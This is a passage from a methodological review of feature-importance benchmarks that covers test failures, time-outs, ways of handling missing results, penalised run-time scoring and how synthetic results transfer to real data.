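
Some methods may fail the order test only because their scores are on a large scale, so ordinary random variation exceeds the tolerance. Pries and colleagues report two random-forest runs on Dataset 3 whose scores differed by up to 0.7, or 70 times the tolerance. After dividing each run's scores by their total, the largest difference is about 0.006, which is within the tolerance.

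### Totals that rise and totals that fall

The 369 methods that failed Test 2, which requires a stable total, erred in both directions: 279 raised the total at least once and 232 lowered it. The number of methods whose total changed varies widely between comparisons:

| Starting dataset | Change | Methods with a different total |
|---|---|---|
| Binary system | Add a clone of X₁ | 188 |
| | Add the clone and Y² | 302 |
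| | Add the clone, Y² and Y³ | 311 |
| | Add the same three and reorder the columns | 299 |
| Null-independent system | Add a constant | 163 |
| Increasing bins | Add features with 20 and 100 bins | 190 |
| | Add a clone of the 1,000-bin feature and reorder the columns | 95 |
| Dependent system | Replace one irrelevant feature with Y² | 203 |
| | Replace both irrelevant features with Y² and Y³ | 194 |
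| XOR | Add a clone of X₁ | 124 |
| | Add an irrelevant feature | 117 |

Whether the total importance rises or falls can help identify the cause. In Dataset 1, marginal and conditional importance both add up to 1 if the measure is explained variance. Suppose an analyst adds Y², which determines Y by itself, and a clone of X₁. The marginal total rises to about 2.05, because Y² scores 1 and the clone scores 1/21. The conditional total falls to 0, because the remaining features still determine Y after any one of them is removed. Marginal importance counts shared information repeatedly, while conditional importance gives no feature credit for it. Both sets of scores are correct under their own definitions but fail Test 2.

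A change caused by the constant is harder to defend, because the constant carries no information under any definition. Even so, the totals of 163 methods changed. For example, the total for lssvmRadial rose from 1.5 to 2. Other methods may have returned NaN for the constant, or varied randomly between runs.

### Which feature came out on top?

Test 11 requires that no feature score higher than one that fully determines Y, and 326 methods failed it. Pries and colleagues also counted how often each feature in each dataset came within 0.01 of the highest score. Features that determine Y often came this close, but there were many exceptions.

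The exceptions vary in seriousness, depending on which feature scored higher:

- **Another feature that determines Y.** In Dataset 12, both Y and Y² are features, and either one is enough to predict the target. A tree that uses only Y may give it a score of 1 and give Y² zero. The method fails, but an analyst who keeps only the top feature loses no information.
- **A feature that partly determines Y.** In Dataset 8, a method might rank the ten-bin feature above the 1,000-bin one. An analyst who kept only the top feature would then lose information about Y.
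- **An irrelevant feature.** In Dataset 11, or in the probability datasets with p = 0 or 1, a method might rank a useless feature above one that determines Y. The top feature would then be worthless for prediction.

The total of 326 combines all three. A benchmark could report them separately by recording which feature scored highest each time a method failed.

### A template for reporting failures

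To diagnose a failure, readers need the scores themselves as well as the pass/fail result. A researcher could process each failure as follows:

1. Record NaN, infinite scores and missing results separately from wrong numbers.
2. List any irrelevant features with nonzero scores and any relevant features with scores of zero.
3. If the total is clearly above zero and no score is negative, divide each score by the total. If the correct scores also add up to 1 and the shares match them, the method has the wrong scale. Otherwise, its proportions are wrong.
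4. Repeat the run with new random seeds, then with the columns and rows in a different order.
5. For tests that compare datasets, give the size and direction of the change. For tests that compare features, name the feature that scored too high.

The table applies the first three steps to five examples. The random-forest scores come from the study, and the rest follow from the definitions of the measures.

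| Method and dataset | Correct scores | Returned scores | Shares | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in nats, p = 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.208, 0.485 | 0.3, 0.7 | Wrong scale |
| Cramér's V, p = 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.548, 0.837 | 0.396, 0.604 | Wrong proportions |
| Mutual information in bits, XOR | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | Undefined | Missed interaction |
| Equal shares, XOR with an irrelevant feature | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Credit for an irrelevant feature |
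| Random forest, Dataset 3 | 0.148, 0.148, 0.183, 0.183, 0.338 | 12.1, 11.7, 17.9, 15.2, 37.7 | 0.128, 0.124, 0.189, 0.161, 0.399 | Wrong scale and proportions |

Each entry should also state which definition of importance the method is meant to estimate, because "missed interaction" here describes a limit of marginal importance, not a software error.

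## Methods that do not finish within the compute limit

Some tests produced no result because a method ran out of time or stopped with an error. Pries and colleagues gave each method one hour per dataset on an i7-12700K, a desktop processor, and ran four methods at the same time. The study needed some limit because it had 468 × 28 = 13,104 combinations of method and dataset. If each took the full hour, the experiment would last about four and a half months.

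They think an hour is reasonable because the datasets are small, but acknowledge that the results may leave out accurate but slow methods. They also note that running four methods at once may have slowed some of them down. The slowdown depends on what else is running, so a method near the limit could finish in one run and time out in another.

The number of methods without a result varies widely between tests:

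| Methods with no result | Tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 7 to 9 | 2, 13, 14, 16 |
| 24 | 10 |
| 34 | 17 |
| 45 | 15 |
| 129 | 12 |

The single method in the first row combines a version of SAGE with the lasso, a linear model. It never produced any scores.

### Why Test 12 has the most gaps

Test 12 checks that dividing a feature into fewer bins does not raise its score. It uses the three increasing-bins datasets, in which Y has a different value in each of the 1,000 rows. At least 63 methods were too slow on each of these datasets.

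The number of values probably explains this, because classification software treats every value of Y as a separate class. With more than two classes, boosted-tree libraries such as XGBoost usually grow one tree per class in each round of training. Over 100 rounds, that makes 100 trees for a binary Y and 100,000 for this Y, which has 1,000 values. Some support vector machines train a model for each pair of classes, which would mean 499,500 models. Because 14 of the base methods share most of their learning algorithms, one slow algorithm can leave up to 14 methods without a result.

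Errors probably caused the missing results in Test 10. This test uses only Dataset 11, which has three binary features. At least 20 of the 24 methods without a result produced scores on a probability dataset with the same number of rows and only one fewer feature, so they are unlikely to have run out of time. In Dataset 11, Y is identical to the first feature, and some models fail on such data. Logistic regression, for example, has no finite best-fitting coefficients when a feature predicts Y perfectly.

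Time-outs also affected tests that have results for nearly every method. Test 4 forbids negative scores on any of the 28 datasets, and only one method has no result. But 129 methods have no result on Test 12 because they lack usable scores on at least one increasing-bins dataset. At most 30 of them failed Test 4 or had no result there, so at least 99 passed it despite the missing scores. Pries and colleagues must have judged these methods on the datasets they finished.

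In most tests, a missing dataset can only help a method, because the method fails only if a dataset provides a counterexample. In Tests 13 and 14, a method needs a change in its score to pass, so a missing dataset may hurt it by leaving out that change.

### The range of possible pass rates

On Test 12, 241 methods passed and 98 failed. The pass rate depends on how the other 129 count:

- Of all 468 methods, 241 passed, which is 51%.
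- Of the 339 methods with a result, 241 passed, which is 71%.
- If the other 129 had finished, the rate could have been anywhere from 51%, if they all failed, to 370/468 = 79%, if they all passed.

The same calculation for the four tests with the most gaps gives:

| Test | Passed | Failed | No result | Share of all methods | Share of those with a result | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
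| 10. Dataset 11 gives 1, 0, 0 | 31 | 413 | 24 | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| 12. Fewer bins, no higher score | 241 | 98 | 129 | 51% | 71% | 79% |
| 15. A clone does not raise the original | 365 | 58 | 45 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| 17. Exact XOR values | 13 | 421 | 34 | 3% | 3% | 10% |

The 71% pass rate for Test 12 is a good estimate for the whole collection only if slow methods would have passed as often as fast ones. That is doubtful because they are different kinds of method. A correlation takes a fraction of a second, while a method that retrains a model many times can easily take more than an hour. Test 12 also looks easier when methods without a result are excluded. Its pass rate is the sixth-highest of the 18 tests as a share of all methods, but the third-highest as a share of those with a result.

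Missing results can also affect how methods rank. The method "sdwd", named after a type of linear classifier, has 10 passes, 7 fails and one missing result, on Test 17. Thirteen other methods in the top 20 have 10 passes and 8 fails. sdwd ties with them on number of passes but ranks ahead on the percentage of completed tests passed, 59% to 56%. The published table lists it first among the methods with 10 passes.

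If sdwd had passed Test 17, it would have joined the five methods in second place. It is much more likely that it would have failed, as 421 of the 434 methods with a result did, and it would then have had the same record as the other thirteen. It ranks above them because it did not complete the test.

### Missing answers and undefined answers

A time-out and a failed calculation both leave an empty cell in a results table, but after a time-out, a researcher could usually get the method's answer by waiting longer. *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies*, whose first version (2024) groups failures by how they appear, describes calculation problems as those that more time or memory cannot solve. Dividing by zero is one example.

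The published version of *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies* (Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a result "missing" only if a real user would have obtained it. For example, a study with thousands of runs may impose a short time limit, while a user with a single dataset could leave the computer on overnight. The paper calls other failed results "undefined", because there is no unobserved value to estimate.

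Memory failures are harder to classify. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2025) groups them with time-outs, since a computer with more memory could produce the answer. This seems right for a deterministic feature-importance method, because its scores on a fixed dataset do not depend on how much memory the computer has. But a user whose computer has too little memory still gets no scores, so a guide for such users should count the failure.

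Whether an answer is missing or undefined can also depend on what counts as the method. Pawel and colleagues give the example of a logistic regression whose well-defined solution a particular program fails to find. The answer is missing if the method is logistic regression in general, but undefined if the method is that program.

The feature-importance study records both time-outs and errors as "no result", but it counts undefined numerical output (NaN) as a fail in the tests of range. Two programs with the same problem can therefore be graded differently. For example, if both divide zero by zero on the constant feature in Dataset 7, one might return NaN and fail Test 4, while the other stops with an error and can still pass because only its scores on the other datasets count.

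### How often studies report gaps

Pawel and colleagues reviewed 482 simulation studies from four methodological journals. Only 111 (23%) mentioned missing results, 92 (19%) gave their frequency, and 67 (14%) described how they were handled. Ten of those 67 reported that every run had worked, so they had nothing to handle. In the studies that did not mention missing results, a reader cannot tell whether every run worked or some failures went unreported.

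The way a study handles failed runs can have consequences for decades. A well-known rule in medical statistics is that a logistic regression needs at least ten cases of the outcome for each feature. The rule comes from a 1996 simulation study with more than 8,000 citations. Later researchers found that the study's results depended on how it had handled datasets on which the regression failed to converge. Such datasets are more common when there are few cases per feature, which was the condition the study was testing.

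### Ways to handle a missing result

Wünsch and colleagues use a small invented benchmark to show what can go wrong. Method A fails on 20% of the datasets and has an average accuracy of 0.85 on the rest. Method B works on every dataset and has an average accuracy of 0.72. On the datasets that A completed, B also scores 0.85, so B's accuracy on the remaining ones must be

(0.72 − 0.8 × 0.85) / 0.2 = 0.20

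These datasets are evidently much harder. The comparison between A and B depends entirely on how the researcher deals with them:

| Treatment of the datasets on which A fails | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out for A only | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Leave them out for both methods | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Give A an accuracy of zero | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Use B's predictions whenever A fails | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If A had timed out and more time would have produced an answer, its overall accuracy could be anything from 0.68 to 0.88.

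**Leaving out failed cases only for the method that failed** is the most common treatment. Pawel and colleagues found it in 35 of the 81 studies whose approach they could identify. It favours methods that fail on hard datasets. In the first row, A appears better than B, although A produced fewer results and its average was never higher than B's on the datasets both finished. Replacing A's missing results with its own average has the same effect, because A's average stays at 0.85.

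**Leaving out the whole dataset for every method** makes the comparison fairer, but limits it to datasets that every method finished. B's score rises from 0.72 to 0.85 because of another method's failures. This approach also becomes impractical as the number of methods grows. Applied strictly to the 468 methods, it would leave no datasets, because the combination of SAGE and the lasso failed on every one.

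Pawel and colleagues show that leaving out repetitions in which some methods fail can distort the results for the others. They reanalysed a 2019 simulation by Carter and others, which compared seven methods for combining the results of several studies. In one set of conditions there was no real effect, so a good method should report one in at most 5% of repetitions. Two of the methods need statistically significant studies as input and failed in 77% of the repetitions. Random-effects meta-analysis, a standard method that always worked, wrongly reported an effect in about 2% of all repetitions. Over only the 21% of repetitions in which all seven methods worked, its error rate was about 7%.

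The standard method had not changed, but the remaining repetitions were the ones in which chance had produced significant studies. Its 21% error rate in the 7% of repetitions that remained accounts for about 1.5 of the 2 percentage points overall, so its error rate in the discarded repetitions must have been below 1%. A reader would consider the method too cautious if all repetitions were counted, and too lenient if only the remaining ones were.

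**Assigning the worst possible score** prevents a method from benefiting when it fails. Wünsch and colleagues cite a comparison of automated machine-learning tools by Gijsbers and others, which gave a failed tool the score of a model that always makes the same prediction. For pass/fail tests, this means counting every missing result as a fail, which gives the 51% for Test 12. This biases the results against slow methods that would have passed. Errors in importance scores have no upper limit, so designers of a graded benchmark would need to choose a penalty, such as the worst error of any method that finished. Nießl and others tried several ways of filling in missing results in another benchmark and found that the choice noticeably affected the ranking.

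**Substituting another method** is what an analyst would probably do if their first choice failed, so Wünsch and colleagues recommend testing the combination "use A if it works, otherwise use B". For example, a feature-importance benchmark could use a sampling method when exact Shapley values take more than an hour to compute. The result no longer describes the first method alone, and a poor substitute can make a good method look bad. Researchers could also try many combinations and publish only the best, so they should choose the substitutes before they see the results.

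Wünsch and colleagues tested this in a simulation of odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome between two groups. Some formulas fail when a combination of group and outcome never occurs, because they then divide by zero. They generated 100,000 datasets of 50 people in each of four scenarios and compared five estimation methods, three of which could not handle such zeros. Zeros occurred in at most 12% of the datasets, but switching between the first two ways of handling failures moved some methods by up to three ranks. Some ranks changed even when slightly more than 1% of datasets contained a zero. With substitutes for the failing methods, two of the best methods kept the same order in all four scenarios.

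**Allowing more time** is the only approach that can produce the missing results. Rerunning the 129 methods on the three increasing-bins datasets with a ten-hour limit would take at most 129 × 3 × 10 / 4 = 968 hours, or about 40 days, on the same computer. Some methods might still not finish. Wünsch and colleagues suggest that, if time is short, researchers run a slow method on a random selection of datasets, chosen before anyone knows which ones are slow. The missing results are then unrelated to the difficulty of the data, unlike in the feature-importance study, where the time-outs clustered on datasets with 1,000 classes.

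Researchers can also change the data. If Y had 100 values, each occurring in ten rows, Test 12 could still compare features with different numbers of bins, and the boosting example above would need a tenth as many trees. Pawel and colleagues warn that removing difficult conditions can hide weaknesses that matter in practice. That risk seems small here, since few people would train a classifier on data in which every class occurs only once. A short pilot run on one increasing-bins dataset would probably have revealed the problem.

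### Penalised run times and performance profiles

Researchers who compare solvers, programs that search for the answer to a mathematical problem, have long had to score runs that reach a time limit. A common solution is the penalised average run time, or PAR. *ParamILS* (2014) defines it as the average run time when each unsuccessful run counts as a fixed multiple of the limit. With a multiple of k,

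PAR-k = (total time of successful runs + k × limit × number of unsuccessful runs) / number of runs

A lower value is better. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three algorithms on 240 problems with a limit of 300 seconds, and calculates PAR with three different penalties:

| Algorithm | Solved | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL | 213 | 54 | 88 | 358 |
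| TCT | 175 | 96 | 178 | 828 |
| TOT | 89 | 196 | 385 | 1,895 |

The order is the same each time, which the paper takes as a sign that the comparison is robust. But the formula guarantees this result, because it can also be written as

PAR-k = PAR-1 + (k − 1) × limit × share of runs that timed out

An algorithm that is ahead on both PAR-1 and the number of problems solved must therefore stay ahead under any larger penalty.

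The penalty can change the ranking when one solver is faster and another is more reliable. Suppose the limit is 300 seconds and there are ten problems. Solver A takes 200 seconds on each. Solver B takes 10 seconds on nine of them and times out on the tenth. A's score is 200 under any penalty, while B scores 39 with PAR-1, 69 with PAR-2 and 309 with PAR-10. B ranks ahead of A only if the penalty multiple is below about 6.4.

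*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) criticises the choice of penalty as arbitrary and points out that a solver's PAR can fall when the limit rises. For example, under PAR-2, a run that needs 310 seconds counts as 600 if the limit is 300, but as 310 if the limit is 320.

The scoring rule can also influence how people design their software. *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023) describes a solver, Drifters, that spent 100 seconds preparing for each problem. It ranked lower under PAR-2 than by the number of problems solved. The organisers note that Drifters would not have used this strategy if the competition had used PAR-2.

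Another option is to record a time-out as "at least 300 seconds". Survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed for waiting times, can use this partial information. *Run2Survive* (2020) applies survival analysis to choosing a solver, and compares the result with ignoring time-outs and with counting them as either the limit or ten times the limit.

Performance profiles avoid a penalty altogether. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, divide a solver's time on each problem by the best time of any solver on that problem. The profile then shows, for every number τ, the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ:

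ρ(τ) = share of problems on which the solver's time ≤ τ × the best time

A failed run never counts toward this share, however large τ is, so there is no need to discard it. In the example with ten problems, B has the best time on nine and A on one, so the profiles start at 90% for B and 10% for A when τ is 1. At τ = 20, A reaches 100%, while B stays at 90%. As *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) notes, the profile includes both speed and success rate. The left end of the curves reflects speed, and the right end reflects reliability.

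Neither approach transfers directly to feature importance, because a method can finish quickly and give useless scores. A dummy method that always returns zeros would have the best time on every dataset. A run should count as successful only if the method finishes and its scores pass the test. Plotting the share of tests passed against the time allowed would show which method is best for a given amount of computing. Pries and colleagues suggest studying this question, but their pass/fail tables record only whether a method produced a result, not how long it took.

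### How compute limits shape the tests themselves

Researchers also design their studies around what they can afford to compute. Pries and colleagues chose datasets that are computationally inexpensive, and none has more than six features. This hides the main practical weakness of BP-FI, which needs the Berkelmans-Pries dependence for every subset of the features. The next table assumes, for illustration, that each subset takes a thousandth of a second:

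| Features | Subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 0.06 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 22 | 4 million | 70 minutes |
| 30 | 1 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | 1 quadrillion | 36,000 years |

At this speed, BP-FI would exceed the study's own time limit on a dataset with 22 features. A program ten times as fast could handle only three or four more features. A method that scores each feature separately, such as correlation, would need 22 calculations. BP-FI produced a result on all 18 tests, but this is weak evidence that it would finish on larger datasets. Pries and colleagues acknowledge that its running time grows exponentially and call for faster approximations, which would need their own accuracy tests.

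In their November 2026 study, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran SAGE only on datasets with ten features, because 50 features required too much computation. SAGE samples orders in which to add the features, and after each addition it predicts Y without the remaining features. They did this for 128 test rows, with 64 random draws of the remaining features for each row. Ten features require roughly 80,000 predictions per order, and the software used at least 128 orders, so one run took about ten million predictions. With 24 scenarios, 50 repetitions and six prediction models, the total was at least about 70 billion. Fifty features would have needed five times as many predictions per order.

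This omission limits the study's conclusions about Shapley importance. The tabular foundation models outperformed boosted trees on marginal importance by a larger margin with 50 features than with ten, so a difference in Shapley importance might also appear with 50.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also ran fewer leave-one-out tests on datasets with 200 rows and 50 features. They removed, one at a time, only the 20 features that were relevant or related to a relevant one, plus ten of the 30 irrelevant ones. The ten are a fair sample, because all irrelevant features play the same role. But excluding the other 20 makes the right features easier to find. Fifteen features have a conditional importance above zero, so random picking would achieve an average F1 score of 15/30 = 0.5, compared with 15/50 = 0.3 if all 50 features were included. They flag these results, whose F1 scores are not directly comparable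 with those for 50 features.

The researchers also saved compute by using four copies of TabPFN-3 in each prediction instead of the default eight, after finding almost no effect on the importance scores in two scenarios. They describe their results as comparing specific computing procedures, not the best that each model could achieve.

They left out a failed repetition only for the model that failed, and if more than 2% of a model's runs in a scenario failed, they omitted its result for that scenario. With 50 repetitions per scenario, one failure is exactly 2%, so a second would remove the result. This limits the bias from leaving out hard cases, but a scenario in which a model often fails would be missing from that model's average, and the failure rate would then be the most important result to publish.

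### What to report

A benchmark of feature-importance methods should publish enough detail for readers to apply a different treatment of missing results:

- **The limit:** the time and memory allowed per run, the processor, and how many methods ran at once.
- **The outcome of every run:** the run time if the method finished, and otherwise whether it timed out, ran out of memory, stopped with an error or returned undefined scores.
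- **Incomplete tests:** which datasets each pass or fail is based on. A pass on 25 datasets should not look the same as a pass on 28.
- **The range of pass rates:** the lowest and highest possible rates alongside the rate among methods with a result, such as 51%, 79% and 71% for Test 12.
- **The cause of failures:** the property of the data that triggers them, such as a Y with 1,000 classes.
- **The treatment of gaps:** the rule for handling them, the reason for choosing it, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results.
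- **Reductions in scope:** any datasets, features or methods left out to save computing time.

Pawel and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with another reasonable way of handling failures and publishing the code and individual results. They also want researchers to report when no failures occurred. For researchers with little time, Wünsch and colleagues suggest reporting at least three things: the results when each method is scored without the datasets it failed on, the results when every method is scored without the datasets on which any method failed, and each method's failure rate. In the study of 468 methods, one method failed on every dataset, so the researchers would have to remove it before they could calculate the second set of results.

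## How far results carry over to real data

The datasets in Pries and colleagues' suite are small, discrete and free of noise. Real datasets often have hundreds of correlated, continuous features that only partly predict Y. Each of these differences could change which methods do well.

### Adding irrelevant features

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues tested whether methods can find a few relevant features among many decoy columns of random numbers (*How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, 2023). In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024), they added 11 existing datasets, most of them real.

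The synthetic datasets have 1,000 rows. In the XOR dataset, Y is 1 when exactly one of two continuous features is above its midpoint. In the RING dataset, Y is 1 when the point whose coordinates are the two features lies inside a ring, so each feature also carries some information by itself. RING+XOR combines the two patterns, and RING+XOR+SUM adds two features whose noisy sum affects Y. The researchers kept adding decoys until there were 2,048 features in total. If p features are relevant, a method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top p.

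The table shows some of the 21 methods. TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for tree models, applied here to the random forest. mRMR selects features that share much information with Y but little with each other. LassoNet is a neural network that learns to drop features, and Relief compares each row with its nearest neighbours. The synthetic scores are averages over all feature counts. The last row follows from the design.

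| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | Average rank on the 11 existing datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 55% | 89% | 85% | 6.3 |
| TreeSHAP | 100% | 40% | 82% | 78% | 14.0 |
| mRMR | 100% | 11% | 82% | 75% | 14.4 |
| LassoNet | 35% | 82% | 45% | 64% | 7.2 |
| Relief | 40% | 73% | 37% | 44% | 9.5 |
| Mutual information | 93% | 18% | 40% | 41% | 9.8 |
| Input × gradient | 34% | 58% | 34% | 55% | 7.5 |
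| Random picking | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% | – |

The smallest XOR dataset has only the two relevant features, so every method scores 100% on it. The methods' scores differ only as decoys are added. LassoNet found both XOR features at every size up to 512 features but, judging by its average, found neither at 1,024 or 2,048. A test with a few hundred features would not have shown this drop.

The type of relationship mattered as much as the number of features. Random forests found both RING features among 2,048, although their predictions were much worse than with fewer features. They did poorly on XOR, where a first split on a relevant feature looks no better than one on a decoy. A neural network could memorise the labels of all 1,000 rows when given 64 decoys and no relevant features.

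Some rankings also depended on how the researchers trained the networks. They changed several settings between the two versions of the study, including the penalty on large weights. On XOR, the neural methods FSNet and DeepPINK went from 31% and 17% to 18% and 34%, reversing their order. The results for random forests and LassoNet stayed the same.

BP-FI, with its exponential running time, would be impractical in this benchmark.

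### Correlated features

Liu and colleagues varied the correlation between features from 0 to 0.99 and measured each method's "faithfulness". They replaced each feature's value with values that were plausible given the other features, and recorded the change in the model's average output. Faithfulness is the correlation between these changes and the method's scores. It generally fell as the features became more correlated, by as much as 90% for LIME. MAPLE's faithfulness stayed fairly stable on two of the three types of data shown, so the gaps between methods changed. MAPLE combines local and global explanations.

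Part of the fall may come from a difference in definitions. For a linear model, a method that treats features as independent bases a feature's score on how far its value is from the feature's average, while faithfulness uses the distance from the value predicted from the other features. The two distances are equal when the features are uncorrelated, but almost unrelated when the correlation is 0.99.

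The ranking also depended on the measure. With a correlation of 0.5, the breakDown method agreed least with the exact Shapley values but did best on "monotonicity", which checks whether features added in order of importance have the expected effects. However, the monotonicity results ranged only from 0.52 to 0.56, and random importance scores got 0.53, so breakDown's lead means little.

### Noise

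Methods that tie on clean data can give different scores on noisy data. This happens on the probability datasets when 1% of the outcomes are flipped, and more noise widens the gaps. If p is 0.5 and 10% of the outcomes are flipped, each feature's score falls from 0.5 to 0.40 under BP-FI and to 0.27 under mutual information in bits. These differences don't show up in the suite because none of its datasets has partly predictable outcomes.

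These are exact values for known distributions. On real data, noise also makes it harder to train the model that many methods need. To isolate this effect, a benchmark would have to vary the noise while keeping the formula and the number of rows fixed.

### Sample size

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) studied the amount of data per feature. They measured it as events per variable, which is the number of rows in the smaller class divided by the number of features. They drew 100 random samples with replacement from each synthetic dataset and checked how often a method selected exactly the relevant features.

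With XGBoost and a ratio of 100, SAGE, SHAP and Shapley effects (which divide up the variance of a model's output) almost never selected the right set of features. At a ratio of 200, SAGE and Shapley effects selected it most of the time, but SHAP rarely did. The models separated the two classes almost perfectly in both cases, so high accuracy did not guarantee a correct set of important features.

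With logistic regression, a ratio of 5 was too low for any method to find the right features consistently. At a ratio of 18, SAGE and Shapley effects did much better. Greedy selection, which chooses features one at a time, made the most stable selections of four strategies at a ratio of 5 but the least stable at 18.

These comparisons did not vary the number of rows alone. For logistic regression, the researchers also reduced the number of features from 53 to 14, and for XGBoost they made the classes more balanced. Passemiers and colleagues varied the number of rows directly by cutting their datasets from 1,000 rows to 500 and 250, and the leading group was still mRMR, the tree-based methods and LassoNet.

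### Cutting continuous features into bins

BP-FI is calculated from how often each value occurs. Continuous measurements rarely repeat, so an analyst has to group them into bins first, and the choice of bins can change the scores.

Suppose X₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Y is 1 when X₁ is above 0.5. X₂ is a binary feature that matches Y 90% of the time, with random errors. The analyst divides X₁ into bins of equal width:

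| Bins for X₁ | BP-FI score of X₁ | BP-FI score of X₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

With two bins, the boundary is exactly at 0.5, so the binned X₁ still determines Y. With three, the middle bin runs from ⅓ to ⅔ and contains both outcomes equally often. The calculation is then:

1. X₁ determines Y in the two outer bins and carries no information in the middle one, so v({1}) = ⅔.
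2. The best guess from X₂ is right 90% of the time, so v({2}) = 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.
3. With both features, Y is certain in the outer bins, and X₂ helps in the middle one, so v({1, 2}) = ⅔ + ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.933.
4. The Shapley formula gives X₁ ½ × [0.667 + (0.933 − 0.8)] = 0.40 and X₂ ½ × [0.8 + (0.933 − 0.667)] = 0.53.

X₂ is now the more important feature, although the data are the same. This is consistent with BP-FI passing Test 12, because that test makes wider bins by merging narrower ones, and three equal bins cannot be merged into two equal ones.

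Very narrow bins again leave too few rows in each bin. In a random sample of 1,000 rows with a binary Y whose two values are equally likely, an irrelevant continuous feature would have an average estimated dependence of about 0.08 with ten equally filled bins and 0.25 with 100. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with several sets of bins and report how much the scores vary.

### Averaging models

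Trained models add another source of variation, because two models with similar accuracy can give different importance scores. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dealing with this. An analyst can calculate importance for each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and calculate importance once.

The two approaches differ because squared error is not linear. If the correct value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, but their average prediction has an error of zero. For leave-one-out refitting, Paillard and colleagues derive this approximation for large samples:

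error after averaging predictions ≈ error after averaging scores × [r + (1 − r)/B]

Here B is the number of models and r is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls by 45%. The derivation treats the models' systematic errors as cancelling out, which is exactly true only if they are equally large with and without the feature.

The main experiments used three standard nonlinear formulas with 20 features and as much noise as signal. Averaging predictions made the importances from leave-one-out refitting and SAGE more accurate. The advantage for leave-one-out refitting remained in a test with 100 features, 25 of them relevant. Permutation importance barely improved, even though the averaged model predicted much better.

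This is evidence that a finding can still hold when the number of features increases fivefold. But this finding concerns two ways of using the same models, so we can't infer from it whether a ranking of different importance methods would also hold.

### When software packages disagree

A method can also fail because of the software that implements it. *xplainfi* compared its results with those of other packages on the same training and test rows. On simulated data with four features, packages that implement the same method gave almost identical relative scores. One exception was vip, which measures error as root mean squared error.

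The choice between mean squared error and its square root can change each feature's share of the total importance without changing the order. Suppose shuffling one feature raises the mean squared error from 1 to 4, and shuffling another raises it from 1 to 9. The increases are 3 and 8, so the first feature gets 27% of the total. After taking square roots, the increases are 1 and 2, so the first feature gets 33%.

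More differences appeared on a real dataset of bike rentals. For conditional permutation importance, *xplainfi* and a Python package called fippy gave different scores to the year and to whether a day was a working day. Both packages drew replacement values from a normal distribution, although these features are categories coded as numbers. The developers think this poor fit, combined with small differences in how the packages draw the values, caused the disagreement. The comparison on simulated data could not have revealed a problem with categories, because the simulated features were normally distributed. On the bike data, SAGE scores from the original sage package also followed a different pattern from those of *xplainfi* and fippy.

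The packages also differed in speed. The developers timed them on 5,000 rows with 5, 10 and 20 features, using a linear model so that the importance calculation took most of the time. Their own package was at least as fast as the others, and fippy was notably slower for every method they compared. The sage package became faster as the number of features grew, probably because its estimates settled sooner. Under a fixed time limit, the same method could therefore finish in one package and time out in another. Researchers should name the package and version they benchmark, and try a second implementation before attributing a failure to the method.

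### Making synthetic data more realistic

Researchers can keep some real data and still know part of the correct answer:

| Design | Features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic copy | Generated to resemble real ones | Generated to resemble the real one |
| Semi-synthetic | Real | Generated from a chosen formula |
| Shuffled real data | Real, with some columns shuffled | Real |

Liu and colleagues made a synthetic copy of a real wine dataset. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the copy's features differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average, and its ratings by 0.23. Ranked by how closely they matched the exact Shapley values, SHAPR, SHAP, LIME and MAPLE came in the same order on this copy as on one of the simpler synthetic datasets. LIME and MAPLE swapped places on a copy of a forest-fire dataset, where SHAPR was not tested. Liu and colleagues still expect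 a gap between synthetic and real data.

Synthetic copies can also replace data that researchers cannot share. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues made such a copy from flight-delay records. Their reference scores come from another explanation method, which uses the prediction model's parameters. Agreement with these scores is weaker evidence than agreement with values calculated from a known distribution.

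**Semi-synthetic data** combine real features with a generated outcome, which preserves the features' correlations, outliers and uneven distributions. For example, a researcher could keep the weather and calendar columns from the bike dataset and generate rentals with a formula that uses only temperature, humidity and random noise. The researcher therefore knows exactly which features have structural importance.

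Marginal, conditional and Shapley importances are harder to calculate. Season now matters only through its relationship with the weather, and the researcher has to estimate that relationship from the rows. Treating the rows as the whole population does not help much, because any feature whose values never repeat, even an irrelevant one, would then determine Y. The generated outcome may also be much simpler than the real one, and a linear formula would favour methods that assume linearity.

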